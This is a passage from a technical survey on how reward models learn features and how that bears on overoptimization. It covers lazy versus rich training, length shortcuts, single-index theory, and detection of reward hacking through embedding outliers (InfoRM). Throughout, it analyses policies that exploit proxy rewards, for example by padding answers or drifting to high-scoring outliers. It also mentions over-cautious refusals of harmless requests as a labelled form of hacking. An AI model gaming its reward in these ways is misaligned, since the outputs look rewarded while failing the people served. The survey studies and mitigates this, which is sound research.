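| 10 (lazy) | (0.80, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.80) |
| 0.1 | (0.95, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.95) |
| 0.01 (rich) | (1.00, 0.01) | (0.01, 1.00) |

On the first dataset, rich training nearly eliminates the reward for length, so a policy gains almost nothing by padding its answers. On the second, it nearly eliminates the reward for quality instead. The lazy network divides its weight between the two features on both datasets, so it partly rewards quality, but a policy can still raise its reward by padding.

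When the target depends on only a few inputs, preferring few features greatly reduces the data needed. Woodworth and colleagues show that if r of d inputs matter, the rich solution needs about r log d examples and the kernel solution about d. With five relevant inputs out of 4,096, ignoring constants, the rich solution needs 42 examples and the kernel solution 4,096. Practical networks probably fall between these extremes. Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initializations put a network close to the edge of the kernel regime, and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that intermediate regimes can generalize best on some tasks.

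### Why a fixed kernel can need so many examples

The gap grows when the target depends on combinations of input entries. A rotation-invariant kernel depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. The NTK of a very wide, fully connected network with random Gaussian weights is one example. In the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, each input has d entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target is the product of two of them, so it depends only on whether those two entries agree.

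1. After n examples, a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of n functions, K(x, x₁) to K(x, xₙ). The labels affect only the weights, so whatever the target is, the prediction comes from the same n-dimensional space.
2. There are d(d − 1)/2 products of two entries, and they are uncorrelated with one another. If we add up the share of each product's variance that an n-dimensional space can explain, the total is at most n. The average share is therefore at most n divided by the number of products.
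3. Renumbering the entries does not change the kernel, so no pair has an advantage over another. Averaged over random training sets, the limit in step 2 applies to every pair.

With 100 entries there are 4,950 pairs, so explaining half of the variance takes at least 2,475 examples. There are 161,700 products of three entries, which raises the minimum to 80,850. With d entries, there are roughly dᵏ/k! products of k entries, so the number of examples needed for a target of degree k grows as dᵏ.

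A network that learns features can do much better, because four hidden units are enough to compute XOR once they point in the right directions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) cites a proof that ordinary stochastic gradient descent finds such units with about d times a power of log d examples.

These figures do not transfer directly to reward models. Pretraining makes some directions in a language model's kernel more prominent than others, so step 3 fails, and a kernel that happens to favour the right combination could learn it quickly. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) makes the related point that feature learning saves the most data when the initial kernel suits the task poorly. Step 2 still holds: with limited data, any fixed kernel can do well on only a small share of the possible targets.

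Recent experiments on small tasks agree with the theory. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* reports that, on the same-or-different task described earlier, rich networks reach the best possible accuracy after seeing enough symbols. The paper's bound on the lazy network's error shrinks as exp(−L/d²) for L training symbols of dimension d, so at d = 100 the bound is of little use below about 10,000 symbols. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes an XOR task whose training data left out one region of the inputs. The rich network classified that region correctly and the lazy one did not. The rich network had learned to ignore irrelevant inputs, which helps only if those inputs stay irrelevant on new data.

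Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal such differences. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a two-layer network trained at five levels of richness had almost the same test accuracy at every level, although the geometry of its representations differed consistently. Two reward models could likewise have the same accuracy on held-out comparisons but score a policy's unusual outputs differently.

### When a shortcut predicts the label

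LaBonte and Muthukumar added a shortcut to the XOR problem, a third entry that equals the correct label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. They prove that if λ is small compared with 1/log d, a two-layer network learns the shortcut instead of XOR, even with enough data to learn XOR when the shortcut is absent. As d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong.

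In the proof, both features grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut starts out about √d times larger. The network soon predicts most examples confidently, so their output errors shrink towards zero, and so do the gradients it needs to learn XOR. Likewise, if a reward model can already predict an annotator's choice from length, it learns little about correctness from that comparison.

A network can still learn the true feature if enough training examples are exceptions to the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse an idealized network with one hidden unit, in which the shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence matches the shortcut's reliability. If the true feature starts with a size of 0.01, their formula implies that it overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of training time when 10% of examples are exceptions, 59 units when 1% are, and 404 units when 0.1% are. The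 one-unit model is optimistic, since the true feature remained suppressed in a simulation of a 10-unit network with 10% exceptions. The simulated networks did learn XOR when the shortcut was weaker, but separate groups of hidden units represented the two features, and the shortcut never disappeared.

Lazy training would not solve this problem, because with so few examples a rotation-invariant kernel can learn a shortcut that depends on a single entry but cannot learn XOR at all. Shortcuts also arise in plain regression, where *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on them can lower the error on data like the training set.

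George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022) compare the two regimes most directly, in *Lazy vs hasty*. They trained the same image classifier, a ResNet18, with its output scaled by 0.5, 1 or 100, where 100 makes training almost perfectly lazy. One task was to recognise blond hair in 20,000 photographs of celebrities. In that dataset, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so gender works as a shortcut. The other task was to tell water birds from land birds, and the background usually indicated the answer. The network for this task started from pretrained weights with a new output layer, as reward models do.

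George and colleagues tested each network on balanced sets in which the shortcut was useless. Early in training, the lazy network was more accurate on both tasks. Later the three versions reached similar accuracy, and on the bird task the networks that learned features ended slightly ahead. Feature learning therefore increased the reliance on shortcuts only temporarily. The early phase may still matter for reward models, because developers often train them for only one or a few passes over the data.

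The same paper explains this difference with a solvable model. A lazy network learns a feature at a speed that depends on how much the feature varies in the data, while a rich network's speed depends on how strongly the feature correlates with the labels. Suppose length and correctness vary equally and independently, but length has twice the correlation with annotators' choices. The lazy network learns both at the same rate, while the rich one learns length in about half the time it takes to learn correctness. If its initial weights are very small, the rich network finishes learning length before it starts learning correctness.

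The same tendency helps with noisy labels. When George and colleagues gave 15% of training images a random wrong label, the network that learned features spent longer fitting the correct labels before it memorised the wrong ones, and reached a lower test error. Preference data are noisy too, so a reward model could benefit in the same way while becoming more dependent on length.

### Distorted features and retrained heads

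A reward model's features can also get worse during training. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that fine-tuning with a randomly initialized head can distort pretrained features and reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data. A small example shows why. Suppose one pretrained feature detects correctness in both prose and code:

φ = a × (correctness of prose) + b × (correctness of code), with a = b = 1

The gold reward is 1 for a correct answer of either kind, and the preference data contain only prose. If developers freeze φ and fit the head's weight v, they get v = 1, which is right for both kinds. Suppose instead that v starts at 2 and they train v and a together on the squared error, using small steps. Both fall until v × a = 1, at v = 1.82 and a = 0.55. The prose rewards are then right, but b is still 1 because no training example involves code, so correct code gets a reward of 1.82. A policy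 that can answer in either form would get too much reward for choosing code. If v starts at 0, correct code gets too little reward, 0.79.

Fitting the head first would avoid the distortion here, but this helps only if the pretrained feature is good. If the feature detected length, freezing it would preserve the mistake.

Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a trained network that relied on a shortcut and retrained only its last layer on a smaller dataset, which made the network much more robust. The method assumes that the network learned the true feature but gave it too little weight. *Complexity Matters* (2024) supports this assumption with experiments in which separate subnetworks learned the true and the spurious features, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), however, reports that in image classifiers, shallow layers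 mostly encoded the shortcut. Deep layers mostly contributed by losing the true feature, and a retrained last layer cannot use information that earlier layers have discarded.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) freezes the reward model's underlying language model and updates only the head during reinforcement learning. This takes little compute and may also protect the features. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that networks that learn features more strongly also forget more when their training data change.

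### Frozen and trainable reward models

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared reward models with frozen and trainable features. They started from Gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned language model, and trained on comparisons from a dataset called Unified-Feedback. The frozen model had a nonlinear head, which gave it more flexibility than the linear head in the theory. They also tested their own method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). It keeps the language model's original output layer next to the reward head and trains the shared features on two losses:

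(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

In the version shown here, the text loss raises the probability of the preferred responses, which should preserve the features the model uses to write. The table gives accuracy (%) on new pairs from the training dataset and on two other datasets of human preferences.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
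| 400,000 | Frozen features | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Trainable features | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Frozen features | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trainable features | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

Ten times as much data did not improve the frozen model on Unified-Feedback. The pretrained features probably do not express everything that determines the preferences, at least in a form that a small head can use. This would be a failure of realizability, which more data cannot fix.

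Trainable features did better than frozen ones on all three datasets, contrary to what distortion alone would predict. But with 400,000 pairs, their advantage was 8.3 points on Unified-Feedback and only 1.7 on MT-Bench, which suggests that much of what they learned was specific to the training data. GRM, which lets the features change but keeps them useful for text generation, did best on all three.

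Yang and colleagues then optimised policies against several of these reward models. They trained the proxies on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold standard. In best-of-n sampling, they drew up to 405 responses per prompt. With proxies built on a 7-billion-parameter model, the responses GRM chose reached an average gold reward of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. Under PPO, the policy trained with the ordinary model began to lose gold reward early in training while its proxy reward rose, whereas both rewards rose with GRM.

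This is the best available evidence that the way a reward model's features change affects overoptimization, but it does not compare lazy and rich training. GRM's text loss gives the network extra information about the preferred responses, and Yang and colleagues do not report how far the features moved under either method. They also leave the frozen model out of their discussion of the policy experiments, though it would have been the closest thing to a fixed-feature baseline.

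Other researchers have optimised policies against frozen-feature reward models without comparing them with trainable ones. *OR Else* (2026) used a frozen Llama-3.2-1B with a head of about a million weights, which ranked only 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly after three passes through 8,000 comparisons. Frozen features can do much better. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong reward models for images and text with a frozen network and a linear head. It also reports that higher preference accuracy does not necessarily lead to better best-of-N choices. Retraining on checked outputs from the policy improved the choice of captions but lowered benchmark accuracy. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures for frozen and trainable features are therefore weak evidence about which kind of model a policy would exploit more.

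Even a comparison that included policy optimization would answer only part of the question, because a model with a frozen embedding may fail on a task that the full NTK could learn.

### Using a kernel to discourage shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the features change and try to steer them away from known shortcuts. Their method, PRISM, uses a kernel, but not the NTK. It measures how similar two responses are in attributes such as length, vocabulary and sycophancy. Simple rules compute some of these attributes, and GPT-4o scores the others. The kernel is close to 1 when two responses match on every attribute and close to 0 when they differ widely. PRISM changes the Bradley–Terry loss to

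−log σ( reward gap − λ₁ × kernel ) + λ₂ × (squared correlations between the reward and each attribute)

The kernel term requires a larger reward gap when the two responses have the same length and tone, so the model has to rely on some other difference between them. The correlation term penalises rewards that rise or fall with an attribute across a batch. In the experiments λ₁ never exceeded 0.1, so the kernel term increased the gradient from any comparison by at most 11%.

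The accompanying theorem gives a bound on the reward model's error on new comparisons that tightens with more training pairs. It assumes that the reward belongs to the space of functions defined by a fixed kernel. With the kernel in PRISM's loss, every function in that space depends on a response only through its shortcut attributes. The theorem therefore covers rewards for length and tone but not for correctness, and it does not describe the 8-billion-parameter network that Ye and colleagues trained.

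PRISM's experimental results are better than its theory, but mixed. On RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning, PRISM scored 87.8%, against 87.0% for GRM and 84.7% for an ordinary reward model with the same base model. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to style, it had the highest average, 71.0%, and its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. The attributes also included helpfulness, which people presumably want a reward model to value. On the hardest third of RM-Bench, PRISM scored 46.9%, while another 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.0%. PRISM's score there is worse than guessing, so something still misled it systematically.

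Ye and colleagues optimised policies with PRISM, using best-of-8 sampling and DPO, and these policies beat GPT-4's answers more often than policies optimised with three other reward models. Choosing the best of 8 responses moves a policy by a KL divergence of only about 1.2, compared with 5 in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Overoptimisation often appears only under stronger pressure, so the result is weak evidence about whether PRISM prevents it.

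### The missing experiment

An experiment that trains one reward model lazily and richly, and then optimises a policy against each, would need no new methods. George and colleagues' scaling carries over directly. If r₀ is the reward model before training, developers would train

r₀(x, y) + α × [ r(x, y) − r₀(x, y) ]

with α = 1 for ordinary training and α = 100 for nearly lazy training. To keep the learning speed comparable, they would divide the step size by α² for plain gradient descent, or by α for Adam, which largely ignores the size of the gradient.

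A fair comparison would also match the two reward models' accuracy on held-out preferences at the end of training, because lazy networks often fit their training data less well. It would match the average size of their score gaps too, because the exponential tilt turns a larger gap into a larger change in the policy. Comparing policies optimised to the same KL divergence would then show whether the gold reward peaks earlier, or falls further, when the reward model has learned its own features.

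## What does theory say once the features are learned?

In a simplified setting, a two-layer network provably learns the feature that determines the reward, from far fewer samples than a kernel method needs. If developers then freeze that feature, the head is a linear model on fixed features, so a fixed-feature guarantee applies. The guarantee still requires coverage, which feature learning does not provide. The setting also contains no misleading feature such as length, so we cannot use the theory to predict whether a network would learn such a feature instead.

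*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) mathematically analyses a reward model from its random initial weights to the policy optimised against it. It reports no experiments.

### A reward with one hidden direction

Higuchi and colleagues represent a prompt and response as a list x of d numbers. Under the reference policy, these numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The gold reward depends on x only through its component along one unknown direction θ:

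r\*(x) = f(u), where u = θ · x

Statisticians call this a single-index model. The function f is a polynomial with a finite maximum. The training label y for each response is its gold reward plus random noise between −τ and τ.

Take f(u) = −u⁴ + 6u² − 3 with d = 100. This reward is −3 at u = 0, peaks at 6 when u is about 1.73 or −1.73, and falls without limit further out. It is minus the fourth Hermite polynomial. The first four are

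- He₁(u) = u
- He₂(u) = u² − 1
- He₃(u) = u³ − 3u
- He₄(u) = u⁴ − 6u² + 3

When u is standard normal, each of these Hermite polynomials has mean zero, and so does the product of any two different ones. The example reward −He₄(u) is therefore uncorrelated with u, u² and u³, which makes its direction hard to find.

Each neuron in the network depends on x through the projection w · x, where w is the neuron's weight vector. At the start w is random, so its overlap with θ, w · θ, is only about 1/√d, or 0.1 for d = 100. If the lowest-degree Hermite polynomial in the reward has degree k, the average gradient on w has a component along θ proportional to (w · θ)^(k − 1). For k = 4 this is about 0.001, and detecting it against noise of order 1 takes about 1/0.001², or a million, samples. For k = 2 it is about 0.1, so about 100 samples are enough.

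This lowest degree is the information exponent. It is 4 for −He₄, and gradient descent that uses each sample once needs about d³ samples. A network can do better if training transforms the labels. Squaring the example reward gives

He₄² = He₈ + 16 He₆ + 72 He₄ + 96 He₂ + 24

which contains He₂. The generative exponent, which Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. For −He₄ it is 2. It cannot be 1, because u and −u always earn the same reward. Damian and colleagues show that the generative exponent of a polynomial is never above 2.

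The table compares orders of magnitude for −He₄, ignoring constants and logarithms. The kernel figure comes from *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024).

| Method | Samples needed | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation-invariant kernel | d⁴ | 100,000,000 |
| Gradient descent, each sample used once | d³ | 1,000,000 |
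| Gradient descent with suitably transformed labels | d | 100 |

### Stage one: finding the direction

Higuchi and colleagues obtain the transformation by giving high-reward samples more weight. Their loss for each sample is

exp(y / β₁) × (y − r(x))²

where β₁ is the temperature for feature learning. At first the network's output r(x) is small, so the update to each neuron is roughly proportional to

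y · exp(y / β₁) = y + y² / β₁ + y³ / (2β₁²) + …

The y² term supplies the missing He₂ signal. At high temperatures, this signal is about 192/β₁ for the example reward, so it shrinks as β₁ grows and the weights become more equal.

Theorem 4.3 covers any fixed β₁ above a threshold that does not depend on d. With high probability, a constant fraction of the neurons acquire a substantial overlap with θ after about β₁² × d steps, each on a new sample. They reach an overlap of 1 − ε after about β₁² × d/ε² more steps. These formulas are for −He₄; in general, the exponent of β₁ depends on which power of the reward first contains the useful signal. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and again ignoring constants and the factor β₁², refining the direction takes on the order of 10,000 steps, compared with 100 for finding it.

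The theorem also requires the neurons' activation function to contain a matching Hermite component. For the example reward, the activation −u⁴ qualifies, but −He₄ does not because −He₄ has no He₂ component. The theorem would therefore not cover a network whose activation has the exact shape of the gold reward.

The earlier analysis in *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* (Nishikawa, Song and colleagues, 2025) needed a temperature that grows with d. Higuchi and colleagues point out that such a high temperature makes the weights nearly equal and removes most of the benefit. They also warn against lowering the temperature too early, because the network might then concentrate on a few misleading samples with high labels before it has found the right feature. This warning is their interpretation of the threshold above which they prove that training works, since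 they do not prove that training fails below it.

For −He₄, we can estimate how many more steps a low temperature requires. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the average squared size of the weighted label, divided by the square of its He₂ signal. The table gives this estimate relative to its value at β₁ = 10.

| β₁ | Relative steps, no label noise | Relative steps, noise between −1 and 1 |
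|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 40 |

Without label noise, a low temperature never reverses the signal in this example. The samples with the highest rewards have u near 1.73 or −1.73, which is informative about θ, but training makes little use of the other samples. With noise, the largest weights go to samples whose labels are too high, and learning at β₁ = 0.1 becomes about ten times slower. The warning is therefore reasonable when labels are noisy, although in this example a low temperature only slows learning and doesn't lead the model to learn a wrong feature.

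Training on the same batch more than once can also give this speed-up, without reward weighting. Lee and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial single-index target from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, if it takes two gradient steps on the same batch. The second step depends on weights that the labels have already changed, so it contains powers of the label y. They also trained a network of 1,024 neurons on the target He₃. Repeated training on one batch succeeded with a number of samples roughly proportional to d, while training that used each sample once failed to find the direction even with far more. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) adds that reusing batches helps only if the learning rate of the first step is large enough. A reward model might therefore benefit from a second pass over its data.

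### Stage two: fitting the head

Higuchi and colleagues next give each neuron a random bias and freeze everything below the head. If φ(x) is the list of neuron outputs, they fit the head's weights v to T fresh samples by minimising

average of W × (y − v · φ(x))² + λ‖v‖²

This is weighted ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The sample weight W makes the fit most accurate where the policy is likely to go. They analyse two choices:

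- Label weighting uses W = exp(y / β₂), where β₂ is the temperature at which the policy will be deployed.
- Surrogate weighting uses W = exp(r₀(x) / β₂), where r₀ is an earlier proxy reward. In the theorem, r₀ combines the learned directions with the initial random head. The argument also extends to repeated rounds that update the surrogate.

The deployed policy is the exact exponential tilt by the fitted reward. The theorems bound its value gap, which is how much less gold reward it earns than an ideal policy tilted by the gold reward at a target temperature β\*. The gap is the sum of three terms.

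The temperature term is the average reward lost by deploying at β₂ instead of β\*. At low temperatures, the ideal policy for −He₄ has an average reward of about 6 − β/2. If the target is β\* = 0.1, deploying at β₂ = 0.3 lowers the average reward by about 0.1.

The truncation term is the loss from restricting the policy to a ball of radius R, measured in the directions that affect the rewards. The proof needs this restriction because a fitted polynomial can rise without limit far from the data. Suppose the activation has degree six and the fit is perfect apart from an extra 0.001u⁶. Beyond u ≈ 31.5, where the reference policy produces essentially no responses, the learned reward exceeds 6 and keeps growing. There, exp(0.001u⁶ / β₂) eventually grows faster than the probability of such responses shrinks, so the tilt has infinite total weight and no optimal policy exists. The policy can then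 keep raising the proxy reward by moving further out, where the gold reward falls towards minus infinity. Restricting the policy to the ball rules out this extreme kind of reward hacking by assumption.

The learning term is the loss from errors in the fitted reward. To bound it, Higuchi and colleagues move gradually from the gold reward to the fitted one. Let π_t be the policy tilted by r\* + t × (r̂ − r\*), with t running from 0 to 1. As t increases, the average gold reward changes at the rate

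(1/β₂) × covariance of r\* and (r̂ − r\*) under π_t

So the policy loses gold reward when the fitted reward overrates bad responses relative to good ones, among the responses that the intermediate policies write. A constant error does no harm. Bounding the covariance gives

learning term ≤ (2M / β₂) × D × (typical error of r̂ on the weighted training data)

where M is the largest absolute gold reward inside the ball, and the typical error is a root mean square after the best constant shift.

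### What the coverage term measures

The factor D compares each policy π_t with the weighted training distribution. It is the root mean square, under the training distribution, of the ratio of the policy's density to the training density, averaged over t. If a policy spreads its responses evenly over a region that holds 1% of the training distribution, the ratio is 100 there and zero elsewhere, so the root mean square is 10.

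This requirement is stricter than coverage of feature directions. In the earlier example, where the comparisons were only between lengths 0 and 1, length 5 was well covered under the linear theory, but D would be infinite for a policy that writes responses of that length.

But D depends on the fitted reward, because the path from t = 0 to t = 1 ends at the policy that this reward produces. A serious flaw in the reward model can make D large and the bound useless. To choose a deployment temperature in advance, Higuchi and colleagues assume a known upper limit on D. They then find the temperatures at which the learning bound is acceptably small and pick the one with the smallest losses from temperature and truncation.

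### Why an imperfect proxy enlarges the bound

For a reward with an ordinary rounded peak, such as −He₄, Theorem 5.3 bounds the learning term under label weighting by a constant times

D × [ β₂^(−1.75) × (1/N + ε) + β₂^(−1.375) × (Tδ)^(−1/4) ]

with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The first part reflects how well N neurons, aligned to within ε, can represent the gold reward. The second reflects the limited number of samples. Halving β₂ multiplies the first part by 3.4 and the second by 2.6, if D stays the same. Keeping the second part constant would then take 45 times as many samples.

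Theorem 5.4 gives the corresponding bound for surrogate weighting:

D × β₂^(−1) × [ C^(1/2) × (1/N + ε) + C^(1/4) × (Tδ)^(−1/4) ]

Here C is an upper bound on how many times more often a policy tilted by the surrogate produces any given response than the reference policy does. Suppose the surrogate scores 1% of responses at 1 and the rest at 0. With β₂ = 0.2, that 1% receives 60% of the total weight and C is 60. With β₂ = 0.1, it receives 99.6%, so 100 samples out of 10,000 almost entirely determine the fit.

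If the gold reward favours the other 99% of responses, coverage also gets worse. For an ideal policy that writes only those responses, the root-mean-square density ratio is 1.6 at β₂ = 0.2 and 15 at β₂ = 0.1. The fit is then least reliable on the responses the policy should write.

Corollary 5.5 bounds C by a constant times β₂^(−s), where s is the number of dimensions spanned by θ and all the neurons' directions. Even after successful feature learning, s can be large, because some neurons never align with θ and the rest align only approximately. With d = 100 and at least 99 neurons, s will generally be 100. Halving β₂ then multiplies the sample-size part of the bound by 67 million. If the surrogate has a single rounded peak inside the ball, s/2 replaces s in the exponent and the factor falls to about 11,600, which is still far too large for the bound to be informative.

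Higuchi and colleagues interpret these factors as a statistical mechanism behind overoptimization. The mechanism is plausible, but a larger upper bound does not prove a larger loss. The surrogate bound is also not always the worse one. For −He₄, as β₂ falls, it grows faster than the label-weighted bound only if C grows faster than β₂^(−1.5). If every neuron matched θ exactly, s would be 1 and the surrogate bound would grow more slowly. Label weighting also has a drawback, because it gives more weight to samples whose noise happened to be positive.

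### How fixed-feature theory applies after feature learning

Stage two has a fixed-feature guarantee because it freezes the features and fits the head on fresh samples. This is the repair suggested earlier for networks that learn φ from their training labels. Stage one learns features in which the gold reward is nearly linear, which the repair alone did not ensure, and the bound includes the remaining error through 1/N + ε. The guarantee still assumes coverage.

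So a network can train far outside the kernel regime and still end with features to which fixed-feature theory applies. Developers could then use a pessimistic head on those features, with an allowance for the part of the reward that the features miss. A guarantee based on the network's initial NTK would describe a different model, one that would need on the order of d⁴ samples to learn this reward.

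The argument depends on stage one succeeding. Suppose all the neurons share a direction whose overlap with θ is 0.9. The best reward they can represent is −He₄ along that direction, scaled by 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, which explains 43% of the variance in the gold reward. A policy that targets the peak of this learned reward gets an average gold reward of 3.9 instead of 6. With an overlap of 0.99, it gets 5.8.

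With enough unweighted samples, the learned reward would also predict 3.9. As in the earlier example of real and invented citations, the tilt does not change the relative proportions of responses that the reward model cannot distinguish. Here those proportions also match the training data, because the samples come from the reference policy. The proxy therefore stays correct on average, and the missing information reduces reward but does not cause overoptimization.

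Label weighting can undo this protection. Suppose the features separate answers into two equally common groups, A and B. Answers in A always have a gold reward of 1. Half of those in B have a reward of 2 and half have −2, but their features are identical. An unweighted fit gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. With β₂ = 0.5, label weighting gives the bad answers in B almost no weight, so B's score rises to nearly 2. The tilted policy then chooses B 88% of the time, and its average gold reward falls from 0.5 to 0.12. The theorem avoids this problem because its features capture nearly everything that matters and its noise is equally large for every response, so label weighting only shifts all the scores by about the same amount.

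### What the theory leaves out

The theory's largest omission is competition between features. The coordinates of x are independent and the gold reward depends on only one direction, so no other feature predicts the labels. This means the theory cannot reproduce cases where a network learns length because length correlates with quality. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent to rewards with several hidden directions, known as multi-index models. It addresses how many samples an efficient algorithm needs to find those directions, but does not address what happens to a policy optimised against the learned reward.

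Reward models also learn from comparisons instead of numerical scores. A choice between two responses has only two possible values, so transforming it, for example by squaring, adds nothing. The Bradley–Terry model may make up for this, because its sigmoid already transforms the rewards nonlinearly. Suppose annotators compare two independent responses from the reference policy and the gold reward is −He₄. If we label a win for the first response 1 and a loss 0, the average product of this label and the first response's He₂(u) is about 0.17. This degree-two signal suggests that ordinary training on comparisons could find the direction from on the order of d examples. If the rewards were a hundred times smaller, the sigmoid would be almost linear over their range and the signal would nearly vanish. Damian and colleagues also describe a learning problem that has two-valued labels and a generative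 exponent of 4, so such labels do not always make the direction easy to find.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) is the closest extension to preference data. It shows that comparisons follow a single-index model even when the function linking score gaps to choices is unknown. The index is a score gap computed from the policy's probabilities, and the paper assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy. It does not analyse how a network learns a hidden feature.

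Noisy labels may further increase the number of samples needed. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that two rewards with the same generative exponent can differ in how quickly the required sample size grows as the signal weakens. The difference depends on the lowest power of the reward that contains the useful Hermite component. For −He₄ that is the second power, so noise should increase its required sample size more than that of a reward that contains He₂ directly.

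The restriction to polynomials keeps the generative exponent at 2 or below, but Damian and colleagues show that the reward u²exp(−u²) has an exponent of 4. They also give strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can find its direction with fewer than about d² samples. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) proves that a specially trained two-layer network can match that rate.

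All these sample sizes are for a network that starts with random directions, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained language model. If pretraining had given some neurons an overlap of 0.5 with the right direction, the pull from a degree-four reward would be 0.125 instead of 0.001, and it would not shrink as d grows. The exponents measure how hard it is to find a feature from scratch, which may be a small part of what a reward model has to do.

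Higuchi and colleagues also draw every sample from the reference policy, while developers who retrain a reward model often collect judgements on the current policy's responses. Rajaraman and Han (2026), in *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study a learner that chooses its own inputs near its current estimate of the direction. They find that the information exponent no longer predicts how many samples gradient descent needs. For a reward of u³, their method's initial search takes about d³ samples, while any method that fixes its inputs in advance needs at least on the order of d⁴. With d = 100, choosing inputs adaptively reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 100. The proof requires a reward that either keeps increasing along the hidden direction or is symmetric about zero and increases with distance from it, so it does not cover −He₄,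 which falls again beyond its peaks.

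## What happens to a reward model's representations as the policy is optimised?

If the reward model is frozen, its features stay fixed during policy optimization and only the responses it scores change. Hacked responses can appear as outliers, far from the reference policy's responses in the embedding space. The best evidence for this comes from reward models trained to compress their embeddings; outliers were a less reliable sign of hacking in an ordinary reward model. If developers retrain the reward model during policy optimization, its features change too. Retraining has reduced overoptimization in experiments, but it makes a step in the proof of the fixed-feature error bound invalid.

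*CoRe* (2026) describes drift under a frozen reward model in video generation. Over 1,000 training steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28 and image quality fell from 68 to 64. The generated videos also became more alike. The spread of their features relative to real videos shrank from 1.16 to 0.74, and they gathered in a region where the reward model gives high scores.

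### Finding hacks in a compressed embedding

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, studied this kind of drift in language models. They used a reward model called InfoRM, which the same group had introduced in *InfoRM* (2024). It compresses each prompt and response into a list s of 128 or 256 numbers. An encoder produces a mean and a standard deviation for each number and adds random noise to match, and a small network turns the result into a reward. Training minimises

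−log σ(reward gap) + β × [ KL( p(s | y⁺) ‖ N(0, I) ) + KL( p(s | y⁻) ‖ N(0, I) ) ]

where p(s | y) is the distribution of s for a response and N(0, I) is standard normal noise. The KL terms put a price on information about the response, which is why this design is called an information bottleneck. An entry that is pure noise costs nothing. With β = 0.1, an entry with a mean of 2 or −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 costs 0.46 per comparison, while a reward model that has learned nothing has a preference loss of only 0.69. An entry therefore has to help a great deal in predicting preferences to be worth its cost. Length could still survive if it predicted annotators' choices well enough, although policies trained with InfoRM did write much shorter responses than policies trained with an ordinary reward model.

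To measure drift, Miao and colleagues compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of s over the reference policy's responses. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response is

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the reference policy's variation. It has the same form as the uncertainty √(eᵀM⁻¹e) in fixed-feature theory, but uses the covariance of responses instead of the data matrix M.

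The experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or went off topic. For every model and dataset, hacked responses had much larger distances than the same policy's normal responses, which stayed close to the reference policy's responses. In a test with Llama 2, Euclidean distance and cosine distance did not separate the two groups.

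If s has a normal distribution, its squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for each response. Miao and colleagues flag responses with p below 0.01 and track the flagged share during training. When they trained policies against an ordinary reward model and used InfoRM only as a detector, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training at the rise produced better policies than a KL penalty did. The earlier *InfoRM* paper used a cruder index. It clustered the policy's responses and summed their distances to the nearest reference responses.

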